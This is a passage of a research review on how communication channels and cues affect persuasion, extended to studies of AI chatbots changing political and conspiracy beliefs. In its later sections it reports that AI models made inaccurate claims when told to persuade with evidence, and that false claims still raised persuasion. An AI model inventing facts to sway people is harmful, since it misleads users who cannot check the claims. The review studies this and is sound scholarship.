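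The table shows how far each group moved towards the company's side, compared with those 47 students, on a 15-point scale.

| | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy message | 2.94 | 3.75 | 4.78 |
| Difficult message | 4.73 | 2.32 | 3.02 |

Video was the most persuasive channel for the easy message, and text for the difficult one. The interaction between channel and difficulty was clearly significant (F = 7.89), although most differences between pairs of groups were not. Averaged over the two messages, text moved opinion by 3.84 points and video by 3.90, so the interaction doesn't show in the averages, just as it didn't in the worked example.

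The experiment is relevant to the prediction about ability to think. Readers remembered an average of 2.37 of the three arguments, listeners 1.98 and viewers 1.92. Readers also felt less distracted. Readers' advantage in understanding seemed to come mainly from the difficult message, but that pattern was statistically significant only in students' ratings of how hard the message was to follow.

Chaiken designed the experiment around McGuire's account, before Petty and Cacioppo had published their model, so the model can explain the results only in retrospect. That explanation works if the arguments were fairly strong, because people are less persuaded by a strong argument when they can't follow it. But both messages made the same case. A proper test would also need a difficult message with weak arguments, which, under the model, should be more persuasive in audio than in text.

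It is also unclear whether the channel changed elaboration. Students listed their ideas about the effects of siding with the company, and neither the number of counterarguments nor the total number of arguments differed significantly between channels. Readers may have understood more of the message without thinking about it more critically.

Part of the effect may have come from annoyance. Students found the difficult message less pleasant, especially when they listened to it. Among listeners and viewers, difficulty reduced persuasion, but that effect disappeared once Chaiken adjusted for both what students remembered and how pleasant they had found the experience. Pleasantness predicted opinion change slightly better than memory did. In the Elaboration Likelihood Model, an irritating recording may have been a negative cue.

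Neither explanation accounts for the difficult text's high score, since readers understood the two versions about equally well. They may have taken the sophisticated vocabulary as a sign of expertise. Readers tended to rate the author of the difficult version as more expert, while listeners and viewers tended to do the opposite, but the pattern was too weak to rely on.

Chaiken also tested a vocal cue by having an amateur actor deliver each message once with confidence and once with hesitation. Students noticed the difference and rated the confident speaker as more professional. Among listeners and viewers, the confident delivery moved opinion by about 3.8 points and the hesitant one by about 3.2, but the difference was not significant. With 168 students in these groups, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

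### Does speech give the speaker more weight?

Other studies, by Worchel, Andreoli and Eason (1975) and a follow-up by Andreoli and Worchel (1978), held the difficulty of the message constant and varied what people thought of the speaker. According to *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (Stiff and Mongeau, 2016), both found that live and video presentations drew more attention to the speaker than writing did. The extra attention made a trustworthy speaker more persuasive and an untrustworthy one less persuasive.

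In 1983 Chaiken and Eagly found a similar pattern when they varied the speaker's likability. A likable speaker persuaded people more on video than in writing, while an unlikable one did better in writing. If video were more persuasive simply because it is more vivid, it should have helped both speakers.

Accounts of the 1983 study differ on whether to group audio with video or with writing. Choriki (1984), in *Source versus message cues in persuasion*, quotes Chaiken and Eagly's hypothesis that the speaker's characteristics would have more influence in both video and audio than in writing. Stiff and Mongeau's summary of the results groups audio with writing. The difference matters for a voice-only AI because it concerns whether a voice is enough to make people focus on the speaker.

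All of these experiments are about how much weight people give to cues. They fit the Elaboration Likelihood Model but weren't designed to test it. Chaiken and Eagly worked from the heuristic-systematic model. Choriki also points out that they varied the speaker's likability but not the message, so their results can't show whether video made people think less about the arguments, or whether people thought just as much but formed a stronger impression of the speaker.

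*An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality* (Sparks, Areni and Cox, 1998) compared powerful and powerless speech in print, audio and audiovisual form. Powerless speech includes hesitations and hedges such as "sort of" and "I guess". These are part of the wording, so readers receive them too. That makes them easier to compare across channels than a likeable voice, which a transcript leaves out.

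The channel changed how much the speaker's style affected attitudes towards the recommendation, but not how much style affected opinions of the speaker. Sparks and colleagues conclude that readers judged the recommendation by its arguments, while listeners and viewers relied more on simple rules about the speaker. This pattern fits Petty's suggestion that careful thinkers notice a cue but give it little weight, although Sparks and colleagues also based their study on the heuristic-systematic model. Hesitations may be easier to notice when people hear them, so the cue may have been weaker for readers.

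Some cues may have less influence in speech than in writing. In *Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics*, Hyman gave female students written information about the source of a mobile phone advertisement, then presented the advertisement in writing or on audio tape. The source's likability mattered more in audio, but its expertise mattered more in writing. If speech made every cue more influential, expertise should also have mattered more in audio. A defender of the Elaboration Likelihood Model could plausibly say that careful readers treated expertise as evidence about the phone, but critics object to this kind of after-the-fact explanation.

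Adding a picture to a voice may shift attention further towards the speaker. *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?* describes a study of the 1960 Kennedy–Nixon debate in which the political scientist James Druckman found that television viewers relied more on the candidates' personal traits than radio listeners did.

### Does involvement make the channel matter less?

*Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* (1983), a study of visual prominence, gives some support to the prediction that involvement weakens cues. People with little involvement in the topic of a discussion gave ratings that reflected quick, superficial judgements. Highly involved people's ratings reflected the arguments, regardless of which participant was more visually prominent. The study did not compare video with text, so it supports only one step of the prediction about channel.

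Braverman (2008), in *Testimonials versus Informational Persuasive Messages*, based hypotheses about audio and text on the Elaboration Likelihood Model. In the first of three experiments, 240 volunteers read or heard advice to drink eight glasses of water a day to lose weight. One version resembled a public health leaflet, and the other was a student's personal story. Braverman expected people who cared little about changing their diet to find audio more persuasive than text, and people who cared a lot to find both equally persuasive.

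The main finding across the experiments was that personal stories were more persuasive in audio than in writing. Factual messages were more persuasive to people who were highly involved or who enjoyed thinking. Both results fit the model, but the findings highlighted in Braverman's summary don't include the predicted interaction between involvement and channel.

The advantage of audio for stories may also come from the acting. Actors read the stories in a warm, informal voice and the factual messages in a professional one, so the tone changed along with the content. The first experiment also included anyone who had spent more than 30 seconds on the message, so some listeners may have heard only a quarter of the roughly two-minute recording.

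### Political video against transcripts

Most of these experiments used one or two messages, so their results may depend on a particular script or actor. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) used 72 video clips and 7,609 American participants in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. One experiment used 48 professionally produced political advertisements, and the other used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19.

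Each participant completed three or four rounds, each on a different topic. In each round, they were randomly assigned to watch a clip, read its transcript or receive no message. The transcripts contained all the spoken words and described the important visual details, so that readers and viewers received nearly the same information. Participants then rated their agreement with the message's main claim. Viewers and readers also rated whether the events in the clip had really happened, for example whether Senator Bernie Sanders had called for free public college.

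| | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video minus text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the claim, video minus text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the claim, text minus no message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Video made people noticeably more confident that an event had happened, but only slightly more likely to agree with the speaker. For example, a video of Sanders making a proposal is good evidence that he made it, but little evidence of whether the proposal is wise.

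Video's advantage in agreement is small in absolute terms, but for the advertisements, video moved opinion about twice as much as text did (about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.07). That difference might matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people.

Wittenberg and colleagues checked whether the advantage of video depended on the message or the audience. It was fairly stable across the 72 clips, and it didn't vary consistently with people's political knowledge or their cognitive reflection, a tendency to question an intuitive first answer. If video works mainly as a cue, the Elaboration Likelihood Model would lead us to expect a larger effect among people who are less able or less inclined to think about the message. However, the researchers did not set out to test the model, and they did not sort the clips by argument quality.

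This is modest evidence against a cue explanation. Neither measure is the same as involvement. The clips were also short and made for a general audience, so they are closer to Chaiken's easy message than to the difficult one. The result is in the same direction as for the easy message, with video doing slightly better than text. The experiments don't show whether video would lose its advantage with a long, technical argument.

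They also required people to pay attention. Someone scrolling through social media may stop for a video and ignore a paragraph of text, so video could have more influence in everyday use. But a well-written article might persuade readers more than a transcript of an advertisement does.

Wittenberg's 2023 dissertation, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, which includes this work, also examines how long the effects last. In a study that surveyed people twice, both video and text changed opinions immediately after the message, and both effects were still visible several days later. A few days is a short test of the model's claim about durability, but the result shows that video's influence can last beyond the end of the clip.

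### Conversations between people

The messages described so far were all fixed in advance, but a chatbot responds to its user. Lipinski-Harten and Tafarodi (2013), in *Attitude moderation*, studied live conversation. They asked 142 University of Toronto students to discuss a divisive statement in pairs for 20 minutes, either face to face or by typing from separate rooms. One statement was that a Canadian who fails to vote is letting down the country.

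The researchers chose students who had rated the statement either 3 or 8 on a ten-point scale of agreement. The two students disagreed in 34 pairs and agreed in 37. Afterwards everyone rated the statement again. The table shows the average movement towards the opposite end of the scale.

| | Partner disagreed | Partner agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 1.44 | 0.32 |
| Text chat | 0.76 | 1.25 |

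Students who met an opponent in person moved almost twice as far from their original view as those who met one in text chat, though the difference was only borderline significant. The movement in chat is hard to interpret, because students with an agreeing partner moved even further. Some of it may have happened without any conversation, since people chosen for clear-cut answers tend to give more moderate ones when asked again. The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so we can't tell how much.

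Comparing opponents with allies removes much of this problem. Students with an opponent moved 1.12 points further than those with an ally when they talked face to face, but 0.49 points less in text chat. The interaction was significant (p = 0.02), which is some evidence that disagreement had more influence in person.

People also exchanged far more words in person than in chat, an average of 1,604 against 334. Lipinski-Harten and Tafarodi doubt that this explains the result, because the number of words an opponent produced was almost uncorrelated with attitude change in person (0.01) and only weakly correlated with it in chat (0.17). They suggest that people who type to an unseen partner focus more on their own thoughts and less on the other person's. But there were too few pairs to rule out a moderate effect of the number of words.

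The experiment did not test the Elaboration Likelihood Model, although the model could explain the result in two ways. Social presence may have motivated people to consider their partner's arguments, or it may have been a cue that made them more agreeable. The researchers measured neither elaboration nor argument quality, so they can't tell these explanations apart. Meeting in person also adds a voice, a face and physical presence at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

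Research by Juliana Schroeder, Michael Kardas and Nicholas Epley suggests that voice matters to how people see an opponent. According to the online magazine Big Think, evaluators watched, listened to or read one of six people explaining an opinion. When evaluators disagreed with the opinion, they were more likely to attribute humanlike qualities, such as thoughtfulness, to someone they had seen or heard than to someone they had only read.

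That finding concerns judgements of the speaker, so it is not evidence of persuasion. A person can think an opponent is thoughtful and still disagree with them. The finding does suggest how a voice could affect persuasion, since people may consider arguments more carefully when they think the speaker is thoughtful. To test this, researchers would also need to measure opinions on the issue.

### How large were the effects, and do they carry over to AI?

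The main results are easier to compare in standard deviations. Chaiken's averages and test statistic imply a standard deviation of about 3.2 points on the opinion scale. The figures for the Toronto conversations use the standard deviation that Lipinski-Harten and Tafarodi report.

| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Easy legal case: video over text | 0.6 |
| Difficult legal case: text over video | 0.5 |
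| Difficult legal case: text over audio | 0.8 |
| Opposing partners: face to face over text chat | 0.4 |
| COVID-19 clips: video over text | 0.11 |
| Political advertisements: video over text | 0.08 |

The smaller experiments found much larger differences. Chaiken had 42 students for each combination of channel and difficulty, so each comparison has a margin of error of about 0.4 standard deviations. The true advantage of video for the easy message could therefore have been close to the 0.11 standard deviations that Wittenberg and colleagues found for the COVID-19 clips. For short, clear messages, the large experiments give better evidence, and they suggest that video has an advantage of about a tenth of a standard deviation. No experiment of that size has repeated Chaiken's test with a difficult message, so the apparent advantage of text for difficult messages is much less certain.

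These results may not transfer directly to AI. Chaiken's listeners couldn't ask what a "wage accretion" was, as someone talking with an AI could, and that may explain much of the disadvantage of audio. The evidence from live conversation is closer to how people use a chatbot, but it comes from conversations between two people who could both change their minds and who each knew that the other had a real opinion.

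Results from human recordings may also overestimate how persuasive a synthetic voice is, at least when listeners can tell that the voice is synthetic. *AI vs. Human Voices* (2024) compared synthetic and human voices in messages correcting myths about COVID-19 vaccines. People found the human voice more credible, and it influenced their attitudes more, particularly when the message told a story.

Finally, people usually know that an AI is not human. Hearing a human opponent can remind us that the opponent has a mind, but hearing an AI may not lead us to think it has one, however natural it sounds. The experiments on trustworthiness and likability suggest that voice and video strengthen whatever impression people have of the speaker. If this is also true of AI, a voice or an avatar would make it more persuasive to people who trust it and less persuasive to people who don't, and averaging over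 both groups could hide these effects.

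## Do text chatbots persuade by their arguments or by cues?

A text chatbot has no voice or face, but it still gives users many cues. They may believe it is impartial or an expert, and they can see whether it is friendly and how long its messages are. We need to know how much of the persuasion in text comes from cues like these and how much comes from the arguments before asking what a voice adds.

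### How much the information matters

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest studies of AI persuasion, used only text. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue, discussed the issue with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statements again. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

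The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions at random. The simplest, to be as persuasive as possible, shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6 points, more than any other instruction. Two techniques that political campaigners use did worse than the simplest instruction. One was moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and the other was deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

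Hackenburg and colleagues also measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made in a conversation. Instructions that raised claim density tended to raise persuasion too, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The average correlation was 0.76, but with only eight instructions to compare, the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Across all experimental conditions, claim density explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

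These results suggest that chatbots persuade through the central route, but a long list of claims can also be a cue. Someone can be persuaded by the sheer number of statistics without weighing any of them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare conversations that contain the same number of claims but differ in how convincing the claims are.

The accuracy of a chatbot's claims also doesn't show whether it persuades by arguments or by cues. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions, even though the information made it more persuasive. People could still have been persuaded through the central route, because a reader who can't check a false statistic may weigh it and find it convincing. Weighing the arguments therefore gives people little protection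 against a chatbot that makes things up.

### Taking the evidence out

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested the role of evidence more directly, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, explained why they believed it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued against the theory, using facts relevant to the participant's reasons.

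In the first experiment, the ordinary dialogue reduced belief by 10.9 points. In another version, the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. The AI still said that the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, because in the second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points in a control group that talked with the AI about an unrelated topic.

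Making the AI less friendly had no such effect. When the researchers told it to inform people instead of persuading them, it did much less to build rapport but used about as much evidence, and belief still fell by 11.6 points. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds also made no detectable difference. But the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so it could have missed a cue that changed belief by only two or three points.

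When Costello and colleagues pooled their second experiment with two from 2024, the effect was about two points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. Trust in the source may therefore work as a cue, but it can't explain most of the effect, because even people with fairly low trust changed their belief by about 11 points.

The 2024 data also provide a rough test of the link with elaboration. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to revise beliefs in response to evidence, changed their minds more, by 3.7 points per standard deviation. The Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts this if the arguments are strong, since such people should give them more weight. However, participants answered the open-mindedness questions about 12 days after the conversation, and changing their minds may have led some to see themselves as more open-minded.

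Most participants whose belief had fallen said that facts and logic had persuaded them. Such reports are weak evidence, because people can credit the arguments without knowing what made them seem good.

### Does conversation add anything?

A conversation might increase elaboration because people have to respond to the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues compared talking with an AI to reading a 200-word message. The conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o (a difference of 2.9 points) and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5 (3.6 points). By these figures, the messages shifted opinion by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10.

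Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested the Elaboration Likelihood Model in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* and found no such advantage. They ran two experiments with 3,681 Americans in total, one on immigration and the other on how schools should handle controversial social and political topics. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view, or for one side or the other if they had none.

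Some participants read a single message, either generic or tailored to their background. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case. Another group had a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the AI introduced no new arguments and encouraged people to find their own reasons for changing their minds. The control groups read or talked about board games.

Argyle and colleagues expected the conversations to produce more elaboration than the messages and therefore persuade more, and they expected the motivational interview to persuade most. But the two messages and the direct conversation had similar effects, and the motivational interview often had the weakest. Most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. Argyle and colleagues suggest that theories of elaboration may need revision, at least as they apply to short chats.

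The result is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the article reports no measure of elaboration. People who read a message may have thought about it as much as people who typed replies. The model also doesn't predict that more thinking always produces more persuasion. If GPT-4's arguments were only moderately convincing, extra thought could have produced both objections and favourable thoughts that cancelled each other out.

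The two studies also differed in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Argyle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76,977 in the UK | 3,681 in the US |
| Issues | 707, across many policy areas | Two divisive ones |
| Length of conversation | Two to ten turns, about nine minutes | Six turns, a few minutes at most |
| Effect of a single message | About 7 points | About 2.5 to 4 points |
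| Effect of arguing in conversation | A little over 10 points | Similar to the message |

Argyle and colleagues' experiments can't rule out the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversations, which were 41% to 52% more persuasive than messages. If a message shifts opinion by 3 points, a conversation with that advantage will shift it by only about 1.2 to 1.6 points more. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so their experiments do rule out a gain of 3 points.

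The conversations may also have differed in how much evidence they contained. Argyle and colleagues had an AI summarise each participant's text in one sentence, and the summaries showed that the main argument was similar across conditions. But a one-sentence summary can't show how many facts supported that argument. An AI can give far more information in a nine-minute conversation than in a 200-word message, while six quick turns may add little to a well-written message.

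The conspiracy experiments suggest that conversation is modestly more persuasive than a single message. Costello and colleagues estimated that a single message tailored to the participant's reasons had 79% of the full dialogue's effect (interval 58% to 101%). By the same measure, the figure for the messages in the UK study was about 66% to 71%, well within that interval.

No one has yet shown whether the advantage comes from the interaction or from the additional arguments. A study could test this by having some participants read the transcript of another person's conversation, so that they receive the same claims without responding to them. If they changed their minds as much as the people who had the conversations, the interaction would matter little.

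### How long the change lasts

The Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts that attitude changes based on arguments will last. A month after the first UK experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. In a 2024 study of conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found an effect about as strong after two months as at the start.

Both results fit the central route, but neither tests it well. The model doesn't predict how much of a change should survive a month, and neither study had a comparison group whose opinions had changed through cues. It is also hard to explain the difference between the results by route, since both AIs relied heavily on evidence. People may hear more opposing arguments on a current political issue than they hear against the evidence debunking a conspiracy theory.

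### Changing who people think they are talking to

If chatbots do much of their persuading through cues, the effect of the same words should depend on who people think wrote them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief in every conversation, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an expert. They also had GPT-4o write in either a neutral or a more human-like tone.

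Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5. Neither the label nor the tone made a detectable difference, which fits the central route, since people discussing a belief they have just defended are probably fairly involved.

But Boissin and colleagues compared two sources that people may respect equally. The label also didn't convince everyone. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly described a human, and 21% suspected an AI.

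*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method and got a different result. The 554 participants believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19, and the AI was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Belief fell by 7 points when people knew they were talking with an AI, and by about 13 when they thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. People considered the supposed human more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the difference.

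None of those three humans was a medical expert, so the label did not work through expertise. The result fits the model poorly, because COVID-19 should matter to people who hold strong views about it, and the source should then have relatively little influence on them. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people who care about an issue may also consider the source to help them judge accurately. This resembles the earlier finding that some involved participants were more influenced by an expert.

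Uneven exclusions may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those in the human-label group. They excluded nobody from the AI group for a comparable reason. If people who see through a deception are also harder to persuade, removing them would make the human label look more effective. The excluded people were similar in age, education and initial belief, but the study did not measure how sceptical they were.

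Labels seem to matter less for single messages. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) also found that the label's effect didn't depend reliably on readers' prior knowledge or their experience with AI. The Elaboration Likelihood Model might have predicted a larger effect among less knowledgeable readers, who are less able to judge the arguments for themselves.

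A negative cue can still reduce persuasion. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot becomes less persuasive when people see it as politically biased. In the stronger of two treatments, people also rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. Under the Elaboration Likelihood Model, the perceived bias could be acting as a cue, or as a warning that makes people process the arguments more defensively.

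*Label Over Logic?* (2026) describes one of the few experiments to vary both the quality of the reasoning and whether it was labelled as human or AI. Participants rated how logical comments were, some of which contained fallacies. Among the 415 people who correctly identified the label they had seen, fallacious comments averaged 3.35 with a human label and 2.48 with an AI label. The label made no difference to the ratings of sound comments.

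A simple cue should have raised both ratings. Instead, the human label seems to have made readers more forgiving of bad reasoning, which is closer to biased thinking. But the participants were judging logic, not changing their opinions.

### Arguing back

The label may also change how people take part in the conversation. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some people believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was another participant. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

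Tomaino traces this to a belief that an AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, and many said this was because it has no real opinions or its position is fixed. They apparently saw little point in objecting.

The finding looks like reduced elaboration, because producing counterarguments is part of weighing a message. If people think less in general when they face an AI, an AI label should work like distraction, making weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less persuasive.

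Alternatively, people may think just as much but have fewer objections. The label would then have biased their thinking, and the AI should become more persuasive whether its arguments are strong or weak. People may also have objections they don't bother to type, in which case their replies would reflect politeness or effort more than elaboration. Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving people strong or weak arguments and then asking them to list every thought they had.

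Other researchers haven't found the same pattern. Ballot and colleagues asked people how much they had looked for flaws and silently disagreed. Scores were slightly but not significantly higher for the AI than for the supposed human (p = 0.06), whereas Tomaino's account predicts lower scores for the AI. Boissin and colleagues analysed what people wrote and found that they used a narrower vocabulary when told they were talking to an AI, but their use of words that connect arguments did not differ significantly.

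| | Topic | Supposed human | More persuasive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other beliefs that experts reject | An "expert" | No detectable difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | A student, a journalist or a trainee social worker | Human |
| Tomaino | Everyday matters of opinion | Another participant | AI |

The topic may explain some of the disagreement. Few people care enough about the best time to exercise to keep arguing with a machine, but someone who distrusts COVID-19 vaccines may have objections ready. An AI may also seem harmless when it discusses exercise and biased when it discusses vaccines. These are guesses, since no one has compared the labels on both kinds of topic in the same experiment.

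### Warmth

Tone is the cue in text that comes closest to a pleasant voice. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested tone with 407 people in the UK, who had to decide whether a fictional city should set aside money for the risks of a flood-barrier project. Participants first read experts' advice to set the money aside. A chatbot then gave everyone the same prewritten arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

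The chatbot was warm to some participants, praising their questions and adding emojis. It also explained its points to some participants, including some of those it was warm to, with analogies from their work or hobbies. The plain version, with neither feature, was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only personal analogies made the chatbot less persuasive by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. With both features, it was about as persuasive as the plain version.

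Nobody had a personal stake in the imaginary flood barrier, so the model predicts that cues would matter. They did, but friendliness made the chatbot less persuasive instead of more. A defender of the model could say that emojis were a negative cue in a discussion of public spending, perhaps because they made the chatbot seem less competent. That is plausible, but Yazan and colleagues didn't test it, and it is another explanation made after the result was known.

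The evidence is also fairly weak. The separate effects of warmth and personal analogies were only just significant, and neither remained significant after controlling for the length and readability of the answers. The style had no detectable effect on the decision. In every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

### From attitudes to actions

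Under the seventh postulate, attitudes based on arguments should predict behaviour better than attitudes based on cues. This suggests that an AI should use evidence to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, which reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. An AI tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition on an issue such as nuclear disarmament or child poverty. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

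The conversations raised the proportion of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, they also increased donations to the organisation behind the petition by 4.9% of the bonus participants could give away.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With only 15 combinations, the true correlation in the first experiment could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the range for the second is even wider.

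The comparison between strategies is more informative:

| | Facts about the issue | Other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: support for the petition | 0.20 standard deviations | 0.07 standard deviations |
| First experiment: signing | 12 points | 13 points |
| Second experiment: signing | 16 points | 20 points |

Facts about the issue were good at changing attitudes but had no advantage in getting people to sign. In the second experiment, they produced the fewest signatures of any strategy. The most successful approach, at 24 points, let the AI combine techniques such as making a concrete plan to act, appealing to emotion and asking for a series of small commitments.

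How much people said they had learned followed the same pattern. Across the conditions of the first experiment, it had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on attitudes and −0.15 with the effect on signing.

These findings don't refute the seventh postulate, which is about individuals. To test it, researchers would need to compare people whose attitudes had changed by the same amount, some through arguments and others through cues, and see which group later acted on their new opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared average effects between conditions, and people could sign straight after the conversation. An AI that has just asked for a signature may get one through social pressure, without changing the person's opinion of the cause.

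Attitudes also changed most among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased most among those who already did. The AI only has to get people who already agree to act on their attitude. The Elaboration Likelihood Model covers how attitudes form and change, so it explains little about how they lead to action. An evaluation that measures only attitudes would miss the increase in signing.

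### How much of this is the central route?

The conspiracy experiments best support the central route, since removing the evidence eliminated about two-thirds of the effect and removing friendliness caused no detectable reduction. The UK study of political issues also supports the central route. The effect of a human label on COVID-19 beliefs fits the model least well, because people were discussing something that probably mattered to them. The petition experiments show that arguments can lose their advantage when the goal is to get people to act.

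These are inferences, because few of the researchers varied the quality of the arguments or measured elaboration:

| | What varied in the arguments | What varied in the cues | Measure of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (political issues) | Emphasis on evidence | Emotional and social techniques | None |
| Argyle and colleagues | Generic or tailored message | Conversation or message | None |
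| Costello and colleagues | Evidence or no evidence | Rapport, warning of persuasion | Explanations afterwards |
| Boissin and colleagues | Nothing | Label, tone | Language of replies |
| Ballot and colleagues | Nothing | Label | Questions about counterarguing |
| Tomaino | Nothing | Label | Arguing back |
| Yazan and colleagues | Nothing | Warmth, personal analogies | None |
| *Label Over Logic?* | Fallacious or sound | Label | Ratings of logic |

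Even removing the evidence was not a standard test of argument quality, because it changed whether the AI gave reasons at all. The stories that replaced those reasons may also have been unappealing in themselves.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (0.02 standard deviations). These studies, too, almost never measured the psychological process behind the effect, so the average doesn't show whether AI and humans changed opinions by the same route.

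Hölbling and colleagues suggest, from their reading of the studies, that AI may be better at persuading through arguments (the central route) and humans through cues (the peripheral route). What chatbots write is consistent with this. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra simulated everyday conversations with five AI models and compared the AI's replies with popular Reddit comments on the same questions. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the AI's replies and 22.6% of the human comments, which relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony.

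Some readers may check each step of a logically written answer, but others may assume it is right because it is well organised. Researchers could test this by repeating the 1981 experiment on the exam proposal with a text chatbot. If weak arguments that look rigorous persuaded people whether or not they had a stake in the issue, the appearance of reasoning would itself be a cue.

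## Does speaking limit how much an AI can argue, and does that matter?

A chatbot can display several hundred words within seconds, but saying them aloud takes minutes, so an AI that talks may make fewer claims in a conversation than one that writes. Voice could then persuade less than text even if people thought equally hard in both channels and the voice itself had no effect as a cue.

The most useful evidence on this comes from text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, then made some of the AI's replies as short and slow as a person's (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

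### Slowing the AI down

In the first of their four studies, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then typed back and forth with a partner who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The researchers instructed the AI models to persuade by giving information. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

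The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the study's issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with the control group, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. Randomly recruited members of the public shifted opinion by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers in a later study shifted it by 6.9.

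Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second study after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In that study, the researchers also restricted some of the AI's replies to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' original ones. The table compares each group with the unrestricted AI in the second study. By that comparison, the debaters' original deficit is 6.0 points instead of 4.6.

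| | Words per reply | Wait for a reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |

The restriction eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters. It cut the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12 but hardly changed the number of turns, which averaged 6.4 with the restricted AI and 6.5 with the unrestricted one.

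### Do the claims explain the effect?

Hackenburg and colleagues think they largely do. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims explained less (75%), which suggests that false claims also contributed to the effect. Participants seemed unable to tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

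Participants' ratings of their partners are consistent with this. The restriction lowered ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much participants had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the partner understood them fell by only six or seven points, and the AI seemed more human with the restriction than without it.

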